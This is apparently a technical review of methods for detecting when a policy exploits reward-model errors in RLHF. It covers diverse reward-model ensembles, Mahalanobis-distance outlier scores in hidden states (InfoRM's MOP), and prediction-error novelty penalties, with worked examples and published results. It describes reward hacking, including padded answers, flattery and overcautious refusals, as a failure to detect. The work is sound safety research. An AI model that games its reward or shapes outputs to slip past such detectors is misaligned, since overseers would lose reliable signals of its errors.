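To test for errors from pretraining, one can change the base model and keep the preference data fixed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten leading reward models by using each to score every token in its vocabulary as a response to a prompt. Llama-based and Gemma-based models differed consistently in which values they favoured. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Every member of an ensemble built only on Llama could therefore inherit the same bias, and disagreement between them wouldn't reveal it. Adding a Gemma-based member would expose the difference but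 wouldn't show which model was right.

A related check in *One Bias After Another* (2026) correlates rewards with how typical a text is of a particular language model. A text is typical of a model if that model predicts it better, per byte, than the other models in a panel do. A strong positive correlation with typicality for the reward model's own base would suggest that the reward model favors familiar style. A developer could compute this correlation for each member on the same texts to see whether they all share this bias. Style and quality can go together, so the comparison should use responses of similar quality.

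Architecture seems to explain only part of the similarity between models. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by about 7. Agreement was already near 40% without either. To check for an architectural cause, one can train a different kind of model, such as a simple regression on length and word counts, on the same comparisons and look at the responses where it contradicts the ensemble. Known limits can be tested more directly. For example, if all the members cut off long inputs at the same point, changing the text after the cut-off will leave every score the same.

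The training objective can also cause the same error in every member. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry training records which response people prefer but not by how much, so the learned reward can be arbitrarily far from the true one even when the training loss is as low as possible. The argument is clearest when everyone prefers the same response, because widening the gap between the two scores then always lowers the loss. When annotators split 70 to 30, the split determines the gap, but it reflects how many people prefer the response, not how strongly. A developer can look for these errors by asking people to rate how much better one response is and comparing their ratings with the gap between each member's scores.

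An objective may also leave out something that people want. The news reward models scored summaries only on consistency with the article. A very short summary without numbers has little room for factual mistakes, so the members may have been correct to score it as consistent. More consistency labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because people would have to judge whether the summary was useful.

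## Training reward models to differ

Different random seeds give the members of an ensemble different weights, but they don't guarantee different scores on novel responses. Developers can instead train the members to differ. Some methods preserve the members' random initial differences on responses whose scores the training data don't determine. Others change the loss to favor differences in the members' weights or predictions. Much of the evidence comes from classifiers and game-playing agents, with only a few experiments on reward models.

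### Holding each member near its random start

Weight decay can erase the members' random differences. Suppose three members of the toy reward model $r = ac + bw$ have all learned $a + b = 1$ but started with $a - b$ at −1, 0 and 1. Without weight decay, they score the padded answer (one correct claim in 600 words) at 6, 3.5 and 1. With weight decay, all three eventually score it at about 3.5, although the data support 3.5 no better than 1 or 6.

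Dropping weight decay has its own cost. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) describes the dilemma: unpenalised networks may overfit, while penalised ones tend to make the same smooth guess wherever data are missing. Anchoring avoids this by penalising each member's distance from its own random values instead of from zero. In the form that *RewardUQ* uses for reward models, member $k$ minimises

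$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{init}}\rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of trained weights and $\theta_k^{\text{init}}$ their random starting values. In the toy model the first term depends only on $a + b$, so the penalty alone settles $a - b$, and it is smallest at the starting value. With a small $\lambda$, the members keep their scores of about 6, 3.5 and 1.

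Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, calculated how accurate the resulting spread is, assuming that beliefs about the weights follow normal distributions. If the data should reduce a single weight's variance to a fraction $p$ of its original value, an anchored ensemble reduces it to $p^2$. With $p = 0.01$, the standard deviation should fall to a tenth of its starting value but falls to a hundredth. For a weight that the data don't constrain, $p$ is 1 and the spread is correct. This bias matters little for detecting novelty, because it lowers the spread mainly where the data are plentiful. The theory holds only approximately for real networks. Pearce and colleagues found that anchored ensembles had an advantage over ordinary ones in experiments on regression, image classification, sentiment analysis and reinforcement learning.

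There is less evidence from reward models. For its ensembles of heads, *RewardUQ* searched over $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.1 and 1, and selected zero for two base models and a positive value for the other eight. For its LoRA ensembles, it always used a positive value. The selection used held-out comparisons from the same data set as the training data, so it couldn't measure the main benefit of anchoring, which should appear on unfamiliar responses. It does suggest that anchoring usually does little harm on familiar ones.

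### Adding a random function that training cannot change

Anchoring controls the weights, and in a large network it's hard to predict how a given difference in weights will affect the scores. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the random difference into the output instead. Applied to a reward model, their method gives member $k$ the score

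$$r_k(x,y) = f_{\theta_k}(x,y) + p_k(x,y),$$

where $p_k$ is a randomly initialised network that stays frozen and $f_{\theta_k}$ is the part that learns. The developer draws a new $p_k$ for each member, optionally resamples the data, and trains $f_{\theta_k}$ so that the sum predicts the recorded choices. On familiar responses $f_{\theta_k}$ has to cancel whatever $p_k$ gets wrong. Elsewhere nothing forces it to, and the members' different random functions should show up as disagreement.

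The toy model shows why weight decay no longer matters much. If $p_k = u_k c + v_k w$, the trained part must supply $1 - u_k - v_k$ to the sum of the two weights, and weight decay splits that amount evenly between $c$ and $w$. The difference between the total weights, $a - b$, is then $u_k - v_k$, which still varies randomly across members. A real network, however, may learn to cancel $p_k$ on unfamiliar responses too, particularly if they resemble familiar ones, and the extra spread then disappears.

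For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that both anchoring and the frozen function give exactly the right spread if each member also trains on labels with its own random noise. Pearce and colleagues' version leaves out that noise, so its spread is too small. Preference data consist of choices rather than numbers, so a reward model can't use the same kind of noise directly, and bootstrapping is the nearest substitute.

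Resampling can't fill gaps in the data. Osband and colleagues point out that if the agent has never received a reward in an environment, all the ensemble members may learn to predict zero everywhere. Giving each member its own frozen random function makes this unlikely.

In Osband and colleagues' deep reinforcement learning experiments, the frozen function did significantly better than anchoring. They suggest that it's easier to impose a belief on a few outputs than on a huge number of weights. With the frozen function, the starting weights also no longer have to provide variety while being a good place to begin training. But their networks predicted the future reward of actions and were tested on how well an agent explored, so the experiments didn't measure how often such an ensemble would catch an overrated piece of text.

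The size of $p_k$ also matters. If it is tiny, the spread it adds can't be distinguished from the ordinary differences between members. If it is very large, small errors in cancelling it will make members disagree on familiar responses.

### Pushing the adapters apart

One diversity method was designed for language reward models from the start. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates and suspected that the adapters were too alike. Each adapter changes a weight matrix by a product $B_k A_k$, where the $r$ rows of $A_k$ determine which directions of the input the adapter reads. The method stacks the matrices $A_k$ of all $N$ members into one tall matrix $A$ and, written so that lower is better, adds this term to the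 loss:

$$-\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert A^{(m)}\rVert_*}{\lVert A^{(m)}\rVert_F}.$$

Here $m$ runs over the adapted weight matrices. The nuclear norm $\lVert A\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $A$, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For two members with one row each, both of length 1, identical rows give singular values of $\sqrt{2}$ and 0 and a ratio of 1. Perpendicular rows give two singular values of 1 and a ratio of $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A higher ratio means the adapters' rows point in more varied directions. Because the nuclear norm is divided by the Frobenius norm, enlarging the weights alone doesn't raise the ratio.

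The experiments used ensembles of five reward models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters relabelled the preferences for Reddit summaries, while people labelled the preferences for helpful dialogue.

| Reward model | One fully fine-tuned model | LoRA ensemble | Diverse LoRA ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 330 million, Reddit summaries | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, helpful dialogue | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

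The diversity term didn't lower accuracy, and it may have raised it slightly with the larger model. Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors between 0.48 and 0.52. The diverse ensemble was better calibrated on dialogue but not on summaries. These errors are hard to interpret, because at 70% accuracy, predicting 50% for every pair would give an ordinary calibration error of only 0.2. Zhai and colleagues probably binned pairs by the preferred response's score minus the other response's score, so that the predictions in nearly every bin were all right or all wrong.

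A plot of spread against KL divergence is more relevant to detection. Zhai and colleagues trained one policy on the ordinary LoRA ensemble and another on the diverse one. The ordinary ensemble's spread rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, where many outputs still had high gold rewards, so these outputs were hard to distinguish from the overoptimised ones between 50 and 100. The diverse ensemble's spread rose gradually over the whole range. This is encouraging, but the curves come from two different policies and don't show whether the responses with the most disagreement had the largest errors.

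It's also unclear how the term works. LoRA starts each $A_k$ at random, and random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. With five adapters of rank 16 on a matrix of width 4,096, the ratio starts above 99% of its maximum, so the term can do little except keep the adapters from converging during training. It also ignores the matrices $B_k$, which start at zero and map each $A_k$'s output to the adapter's output.

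The ranking loss in the paper creates a further problem because it applies to the members' mean score. Two members with margins of 5 and −3 on a training pair have the same mean margin, and so the same loss, as two members with margins of 1 and 1. Members can therefore disagree on familiar data without increasing the loss, as long as their differences cancel out. Giving each member its own ranking loss, as *RewardUQ* does, would stop these differences from cancelling out in the loss. Zhai and colleagues themselves note that computing singular values takes time and that the method may be too cautious about good responses that are only slightly unusual.

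### Agreeing on labelled data and disagreeing elsewhere

Differences between weights matter only if they change predictions, so another approach trains the predictions to differ directly. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis for classifiers. It trains several heads on one encoder. Each head must predict the labels on the training data, while on a separate unlabelled set the heads' predictions should be statistically independent. The loss is

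$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's, averaged over the unlabelled set. It is zero when the two predictions are independent. The last term keeps a head from giving the same label to every unlabelled input.

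Training two heads to differ can separate accuracy from length even when the preferred response in every labelled comparison is both more accurate and longer. Suppose each head predicts that the first response wins with probability $\sigma(a u + b v)$, with its own weights $a$ and $b$. Here $u$ is +1 if the first response is more accurate and −1 if it is less accurate, and $v$ is +1 if it is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The unlabelled pairs contain all four combinations of $u$ and $v$ equally often.

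Fitting the labels raises $a + b$ to, say, 4 in both heads, so each gives the preferred response a probability of 98%. The labels don't determine $a - b$. On a mixed pair, where the first response is more accurate but shorter, head 1 happens to give it 55% and head 2 gives it 52%. Write these as 0.5 plus a lean, $e_1 = 0.05$ and $e_2 = 0.02$. The probability that the heads make the same prediction on a mixed pair is

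$$\tfrac12 + 2e_1e_2.$$

Training pushes each head away from the other's preference. Both heads start out favouring the shorter response, but head 1 favours it more strongly, so it pushes head 2 harder than head 2 pushes back. Head 2 soon switches to favouring the longer response, and from then on each head's preference strengthens the other's. Near the start, the sum of their preferences for the shorter response shrinks at the same rate as the difference between them grows. By the time the difference has grown tenfold, head 1 gives the shorter response a probability of about 65%, and head 2 gives it about 35%.

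| Stage | Head 1 on a mixed pair | Head 2 on a mixed pair | Same prediction, all unlabelled pairs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fitted | 55% | 52% | 73% | 0.11 |
| Heads moving apart | 65% | 35% | 71% | 0.09 |
| Head 1 uses accuracy, head 2 uses length | 98% | 2% | 50% | 0 |
| For comparison, both use accuracy | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0.54 |

The loss reaches its minimum when one head relies on accuracy and the other on length. Their margins on the mixed pair are then +4 and −4, so the standard deviation is 4, up from 0.06 before they separated. On pairs like those in the training data, both heads still favour the preferred response by a margin of 4.

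Lee and colleagues chose independence over simple opposition because a head that always contradicts another can rely on exactly the same features and just reverse the answer. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) uses opposition anyway. Its method, D-BAT, trains predictors to agree on the training data and disagree on data from elsewhere. With two classes, the second part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that two predictors give different answers:

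$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

The two losses suit different unlabelled sets. If the set contained only mixed pairs, a head using accuracy and a head using length would disagree on every pair. D-BAT's loss would be close to its minimum, but the heads' mutual information would be 0.54, so DivDis would push them away from this useful solution. If the set also contained pairs like the training data, D-BAT would penalise the heads for agreeing on pairs where they must agree to fit the labels.

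Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on image and text classification. In a simple task with three input dimensions, independently trained networks each used a roughly equal mix of all three, while the DivDis heads relied on different ones. A harder task used bird photographs, and every waterbird in the training images had a water background and every landbird a land background. DivDis trained two heads, then used 16 labelled images to choose the better one. The chosen head was right 82.4% of the time on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. An ordinary ensemble of two scored 34.8% on the same measure, and choosing its better member with the same kind of labels raised that only to 36.0%, because different random seeds had not produced a member that relied on the bird.

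These results show that the loss can find a feature that ordinary training ignores, but they measure the accuracy of one selected head, not how well disagreement detects errors. *Agree to Disagree* reports better uncertainty estimates and better detection of unfamiliar inputs, again for classifiers. The 2026 survey of uncertainty methods for reward models in *RewardUQ* lists ensembles built with different random seeds, resampled data, multiple heads, adapters and dropout, but none trained to disagree on unlabelled responses.

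### The price of forced disagreement

In the example above, head 2 gets every mixed pair wrong if people want accuracy, and the average of the heads favours neither the accurate answer nor the long one. Diversity can therefore make the rewards worse. A developer can avoid this by taking scores from an ordinary reward model and using the diverse heads only to flag novel inputs. Each DivDis training step takes about twice as much compute as usual because it also processes an unlabelled batch.

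Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) give a broader warning in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. In a study of nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers, methods that encouraged members to make different predictions could help small networks but harmed the large ones. Discouraging diversity often did large networks no harm. An identity for squared error suggests why:

$$(\bar r - r^*)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (r_i - r^*)^2 - \frac1n\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

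The error of the mean score $\bar r$ equals the members' average error minus their spread. If two members both give a response its true reward of 1, pushing their scores to 0 and 2 leaves the mean correct but makes each member wrong by 1. If the scores become 0 and 1.5 instead, the mean is wrong too. Large networks already fit familiar data well, so disagreement on that data can improve accuracy only slightly but can reduce it considerably.

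This is strong evidence against demanding diversity everywhere, but it applies less directly to a detector, for which spread is useful even when it doesn't improve the mean. It also applies less directly to DivDis and D-BAT, which ask for disagreement on separate unlabelled data, where several answers may fit everything the members have learned. However, this distinction matters only if the labels leave more than one answer open. Lee and colleagues note that DivDis won't find diverse heads when only one function fits the training data, and its record on less extreme problems is mixed. On a standard benchmark of celebrity photographs, DivDis had 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a rival method tuned with group labels and 40.6% for the same rival tuned without them.

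The choice of unlabelled data limits which errors the members' disagreement can reveal. If flattery never varies in the unlabelled pairs, the loss does not push the members to treat it differently, and they may all overrate it. *Agree to Disagree* warns of a different failure, in which members satisfy the loss by learning to tell the unlabelled data from the training data because that is easier than learning diverse features. For example, if all the unlabelled responses came from one other model with a distinctive style, two reward models could agree on ordinary text and contradict each other whenever they detected that style. Their disagreement would then reveal the style but miss an overrated response in a familiar style.

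Diversity also causes false alarms when ensemble members differ on features that don't affect the reward. Suppose 100 features never varied in training, and only one of them matters to people. Random starts or frozen random functions give every member an independent random weight on each feature. If a harmless response changes the 99 irrelevant features by one unit each, and a harmful response changes only the relevant feature by one unit, the typical spread is about ten times ($\sqrt{99}$) larger for the harmless response. Both responses are novel, so the disagreement measures novelty correctly, but an alarm threshold high enough to pass the harmless response would miss the harmful one. Training the encoder on preferences first may help if it removes irrelevant details from the hidden state, though it may remove relevant ones too.

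### What to vary first, and how to check it

If the budget allows several full reward models, varying the base model makes more sense than varying only the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing the pretraining seed exposed about twice as much false gain as changing only the fine-tuning seed. A developer who can't afford to pretrain can use published base models from different families, though these share many errors too. The reward models should be of similar quality, because a much weaker one adds disagreement mostly by making mistakes that the others don't.

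If only one encoder fits in memory, anchored heads with random starts require the fewest resources, preferably on an encoder already tuned as a reward model. Zhang and colleagues warn that sharing the whole encoder may considerably limit diversity, so they gave each member its own adapter. Their evidence that adapters help is modest. On MT-Bench, which grades multi-turn conversations out of ten, policies trained with three adapters averaged 4.35 and those trained with three heads averaged 4.20, a difference of about one standard error.

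A disagreement loss is worth the extra data and tuning mainly when the developer already suspects a particular ambiguity, such as accuracy and length rising together. The pairs that separate accuracy from length need no labels. The developer can create them by shortening accurate answers and padding inaccurate ones, or can sample responses from a policy partway through optimisation. Editing both kinds of answer in a similar way makes it harder for the heads to use the edits as a signal.

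A larger spread isn't evidence that the developer's chosen method worked. In an invented example, an ensemble's spread averages 0.2 on familiar responses and 0.5 on badly overrated ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. If the spread is normally distributed in each group, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 75% of the overrated responses. Adding a diversity term then raises the averages to 0.6 and 0.9 and both standard deviations to 0.3. The overrated responses now have nearly twice the spread, but a threshold reset to keep false alarms at 1% catches only 9% of them.

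A fair test of a diversity method compares two ensembles of the same size, trained on the same preference comparisons, one with the method and one without. Each ensemble gets its own threshold, set so that both have the same false-alarm rate, and the measure is how many overrated responses each one flags. The test responses should include optimised ones with reliable labels. The same test should be used to choose the weight of the diversity term, on responses kept out of the final evaluation, because choosing it by accuracy on familiar comparisons will tend to favour a weight near zero.

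Two smaller checks can explain a disappointing result. The first compares edits to responses that people don't care about, such as changing the names in a story, with edits that they do care about, such as reversing a conclusion. If the diversity method raises the spread in scores equally for both, it has mostly added false alarms. The second check is for a disagreement loss, and leaves one kind of unlabelled response out of training. For example, an ensemble could be trained to disagree about responses with edited lengths, then tested on unfounded flattery. If it also disagrees about the flattery, it has learned something more general than its training examples. If it disagrees only about length, the developer will need unlabelled examples of every kind of error that the alarm is supposed to catch.

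## Scoring outliers in a reward model's hidden states

A developer with only one reward model can't measure disagreement, but can examine the hidden state from which that model computes its score. If a new response's hidden state lies far from those of ordinary responses, the final layer is scoring an input unlike those it was trained on. This check requires no examples of the errors the developer hopes to catch.

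### Measuring the distance

The developer first runs several thousand reference responses, usually from the starting policy, through the reward model and records the hidden state for each. The next step is to compute the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. A new response with hidden state $z$ then gets the Mahalanobis distance

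$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference responses vary little.

Suppose that a hidden state has only two dimensions, the number of correct claims and the length in hundreds of words. The reference answers average 4 on both, with a variance of 1 on each and a correlation of 0.8, since longer answers tend to contain more correct claims. Then

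$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A padded answer with 3 claims in 500 words deviates from the mean by $(-1, 1)$, so $D^2 = (1 + 1 + 1.6)/0.36 = 10$.

| Answer | Correct claims | Length | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, accurate | 6 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
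| Padded | 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Very long, accurate | 8 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The padded answer is closer to the mean in straight-line distance than the long, accurate answer, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger because it does not follow the usual relation between claims and length.

If the hidden states are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. With two dimensions, 1% of ordinary responses have a distance $D$ above 3.03. Flagging responses above that threshold would catch the padded answer but not the long, accurate one. It would also wrongly flag the very long, accurate answer.

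Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which makes $\Sigma$ hard to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions, the matrix can't be inverted unless there are more than 4,096 reference responses. Even with 10,000, the squared distance of a new ordinary response averages about 6,900 instead of the theoretical 4,096, and nearly every ordinary response would exceed the chi-squared threshold of about 4,310. With 128 dimensions and the same 10,000 responses, the average is only about 1% too high. Setting the threshold from the distances of held-out familiar responses, like the quantile threshold for disagreement, corrects the false-alarm rate. The distances are still noisy, however, so there is good reason to use a smaller hidden state.

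### Compressing the hidden state

InfoRM is a reward model with a small hidden state, trained to keep only information that helps to predict preferences. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend a 2024 conference paper on the method. An encoder turns each response into a normal distribution over a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, with its own mean and standard deviation for each number. Training draws a random vector $z$ from this distribution, and a small network $g$ computes the score from it. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

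$$-\log\sigma\big(g(z^+) - g(z^-)\big) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z\mid y)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big).$$

The second term is the information bottleneck. If a dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response, it adds nothing to the loss but provides no information about the response. A dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 provides precise information but has a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, which adds 0.38 to the loss at $\beta = 0.1$. Training therefore tends to keep a dimension informative only when this reduces the preference loss by more than the KL term adds.

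The compression doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. InfoRM did about as well as a standard reward model on held-out comparisons from the training sources, and it did better on RewardBench with all four base models. For example, it scored 68.7% against the standard model's 64.9% with Llama 2 7B, and 78.5% against 77.3% with Qwen2.5 7B.

The more important finding for novelty detection is that reward-hacking responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances from the supervised model's responses in InfoRM's compressed space than normal responses did. The supervised model is the policy before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues trained policies based on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and collected their responses on 15 data sets. GPT-4 labelled a response as reward hacking if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution or strayed far from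 the question. Straight-line and cosine distances didn't separate the reward-hacking and normal responses well in the one setting where the researchers compared them.

This is encouraging evidence from fairly recent models, but it has two weaknesses. The results are plots of the distances, with no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. GPT-4's label also covered only three conspicuous kinds of failure, and a persuasive but false answer might not have received the label or had a large distance.

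It's also unclear whether the method works on an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues found that some outliers in a standard model's hidden states weren't reward hacking, and they conclude that the pattern is specific to InfoRM's compressed space. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which keeps neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances. A detector built on an existing reward model may not work as well, but a developer could test it with labelled responses. The detector also doesn't have to supply the reward, since Miao and colleagues used InfoRM's space to examine policies trained on other reward models.

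### Detecting and penalising outliers

The 2025 paper's detection statistic is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of a policy's responses whose squared distance is improbably large under the chi-squared distribution. At the 1% level with 128 dimensions, the cut-off is a squared distance of about 168, or a distance of about 13. An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%. During reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

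The 1% figure depends on the hidden states being normally distributed. To bring them closer to a normal distribution, Miao and colleagues keep only reference responses within a high-probability region and apply a mapping that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. Removing extreme responses can shrink the estimated covariance, so more than 1% of ordinary responses may exceed the cut-off. The quantile method is safer for flagging individual responses.

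MOP was still useful for deciding when to stop training. With Llama 2 7B, stopping when MOP indicated a problem gave better results on two sets of helpfulness prompts than training with a KL penalty. MOP also helped to choose the bottleneck strength $\beta$, since it rose late in training when $\beta$ was below 0.1 but not at 0.1 or above.

The distance can also enter the reward directly. Miao and colleagues train the policy on

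$$r(x,y) - \gamma\,D(z),$$

and recommend $\gamma = 0.1$. Their reward models learned from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, and PPO used prompts from both sets in roughly equal numbers. GPT-4 then compared responses from policies trained in different ways. The first two columns of results below compare InfoRM plus the distance penalty with an ensemble whose reward was lower when its members disagreed. The last two compare it with InfoRM alone. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

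| Base model | Against ensemble, helpful | Against ensemble, harmless | Against InfoRM alone, helpful | Against InfoRM alone, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.3–15.9 | 56.5–10.8 | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.1–15.6 | 59.4–15.5 | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0–16.9 | 58.3–12.6 | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.3–20.1 | 58.1–8.4 | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 |

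The method beat the ensemble in every comparison, but most of the advantage came from the compressed reward model. Without the distance penalty, InfoRM beat the ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6% on helpful prompts with Llama 2. The penalty clearly helped on harmless prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some reward hacking, but it often helped only slightly on helpful prompts. These results therefore don't show that distance is a better warning sign than disagreement. Testing that would require computing both on the same responses and checking which predicts errors better.

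The usual KL penalty is the alternative to penalising distance. When each was added to InfoRM with Llama 2, the distance penalty won 57.0% of comparisons and lost 13.0% on helpful prompts, but won only 30.0% and lost 24.2% on harmless ones. Miao and colleagues suggest that KL restricts the policy more because it limits changes in the probability of each token, while the distance penalty allows many differently worded responses that have similar compressed hidden states.

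Policies trained with the distance penalty also had low MOP, but this is weak evidence that they stopped hacking. MOP uses the same distance that the penalty reduces, so a policy could lower both by producing bad responses with ordinary hidden states. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because they don't use the distance.

### Predicting the hidden state

One way to detect outliers without estimating a covariance matrix is to train a second network to predict the reward model's hidden states on ordinary responses. If this network predicts poorly on a new response, the response is probably unfamiliar. The idea comes from random network distillation, which encourages game-playing agents to explore by rewarding them for reaching states where a predictor makes large errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead subtracts the error from a response's reward.

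Their target $T(x,y)$ is the hidden state after the tenth layer of a reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. A lightweight predictor $P$ learns to reproduce it on responses that Llama 3.2 3B wrote to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. This requires prompts but no preference labels. In best-of-n, the adjusted score is

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

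after standardising both terms. In the experiments $\lambda$ works as a mixing weight, with 0 for reward alone and 1 for novelty alone.

The table shows the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on harder maths problems and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Test set | Reward alone | Novelty alone | Both |
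|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, subtracting the error prevented most of the decline. The combined score's accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from its peak, although the text claims that accuracy rose steadily with $n$. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. This is as much evidence that this reward model is weak on those tasks as it is evidence that the detector works.

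Formatting may explain some of the gain. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked response of 1,000 was wrong and ignored that format, and the combined score ranked it 996th. In another, a correct, properly formatted answer moved from 976th under the reward model to first under the combined score. Yu and colleagues note that on easy problems the novelty score at least filters out badly formatted responses. A simple format check might have captured part of the improvement, so it would have been a useful baseline.

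Accuracy on GSM8K at $n = 512$ never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor had to reproduce the output of a randomly initialised network, compared with 81.0% when it had to reproduce reward-model features. Larger predictors roughly halved the reconstruction error, but their final accuracies were lower, at 78.4 to 80.2% against 81.3 to 82.2% for the lightweight ones. Yu and colleagues think that the larger predictors also learned to reproduce the hidden states of unfamiliar responses, which would remove the signal used to detect them.

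A linear example shows why prediction error resembles a distance. Suppose the target and the predictor each multiply an input vector by a matrix, and all the training inputs lie in a subspace $V$. Gradient descent changes the predictor's weights only along $V$. The weights keep their random starting values in directions orthogonal to $V$, and these values don't match the target's. The squared error is therefore roughly proportional to the squared distance between the input and $V$. Ensemble members that start from different random weights disagree for the same reason.

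In this simplified setting, Yu and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, best-of-n with the adjusted score achieves nearly all of the true reward that always choosing the truly best response would, while ordinary best-of-n does not. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right within $V$ and that the true reward ignores everything outside it, so nothing new about a response can make it better.

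Yu and colleagues didn't test their method against an ensemble. They argue that ensembles take too many resources because they require several reward models, and they say computing their novelty score takes about as much compute as computing the reward. Scoring with their method therefore takes about as much compute as running two ensemble members, although training the predictor requires no preference data.

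### Why disagreement among heads is also a distance

When the members of an ensemble are linear heads on one frozen encoder, their disagreement is exactly related to a distance in hidden-state space. Each head computes a reward $r = w^\top z$ from the hidden state $z$. Suppose the weights $w$ have a normal prior with mean 0 and covariance $I/\lambda$. Comparison $j$ provides information about $w$ only through the difference between its two hidden states, $\Delta_j = z_j^+ - z_j^-$, because the Bradley-Terry probability is $\sigma(w^\top\Delta_j)$.

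The second derivative of $-\log\sigma(w^\top\Delta_j)$ is $p_j(1-p_j)\,\Delta_j\Delta_j^\top$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability. Adding up these terms and the contribution from the starting distribution gives

$$H = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\Delta_j\Delta_j^\top + \lambda I.$$

Near the best weights $\hat w$, the posterior distribution (the range of weights that remain plausible after seeing the data) is approximately normal with covariance $H^{-1}$. The variance of a new response's score is therefore

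$$\operatorname{Var}(w^\top z) = z^\top\,\mathbb E\big[(w-\hat w)(w-\hat w)^\top\big]\,z = z^\top H^{-1} z.$$

If a developer drew more and more heads from this distribution, the variance of their scores would approach $z^\top H^{-1}z$. A Bayesian linear head computes that limit directly, without the sampling noise of a small ensemble. The variance of a margin over a reference response with hidden state $z_0$ is $(z - z_0)^\top H^{-1}(z - z_0)$. This has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance from $z_0$, with $H$ in place of the covariance matrix.

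The choice of matrix matters, though. In the earlier example, suppose that there were 100 training comparisons and that in each one the preferred answer had one more correct claim and 100 more words than the other. With $\lambda = 1$ and each comparison given a weight of 1 instead of $p_j(1-p_j)$, as in *RewardUQ*,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}101 & 100\\ 100 & 101\end{pmatrix}.$$

The next table uses the average reference answer as $z_0$.

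| Answer | Mahalanobis distance | Standard deviation of the margin across heads |
|---|---|---|
| Long, accurate | 2.1 | 0.20 |
| Very long, accurate | 4.2 | 0.40 |
| Padded | 3.2 | 1.41 |

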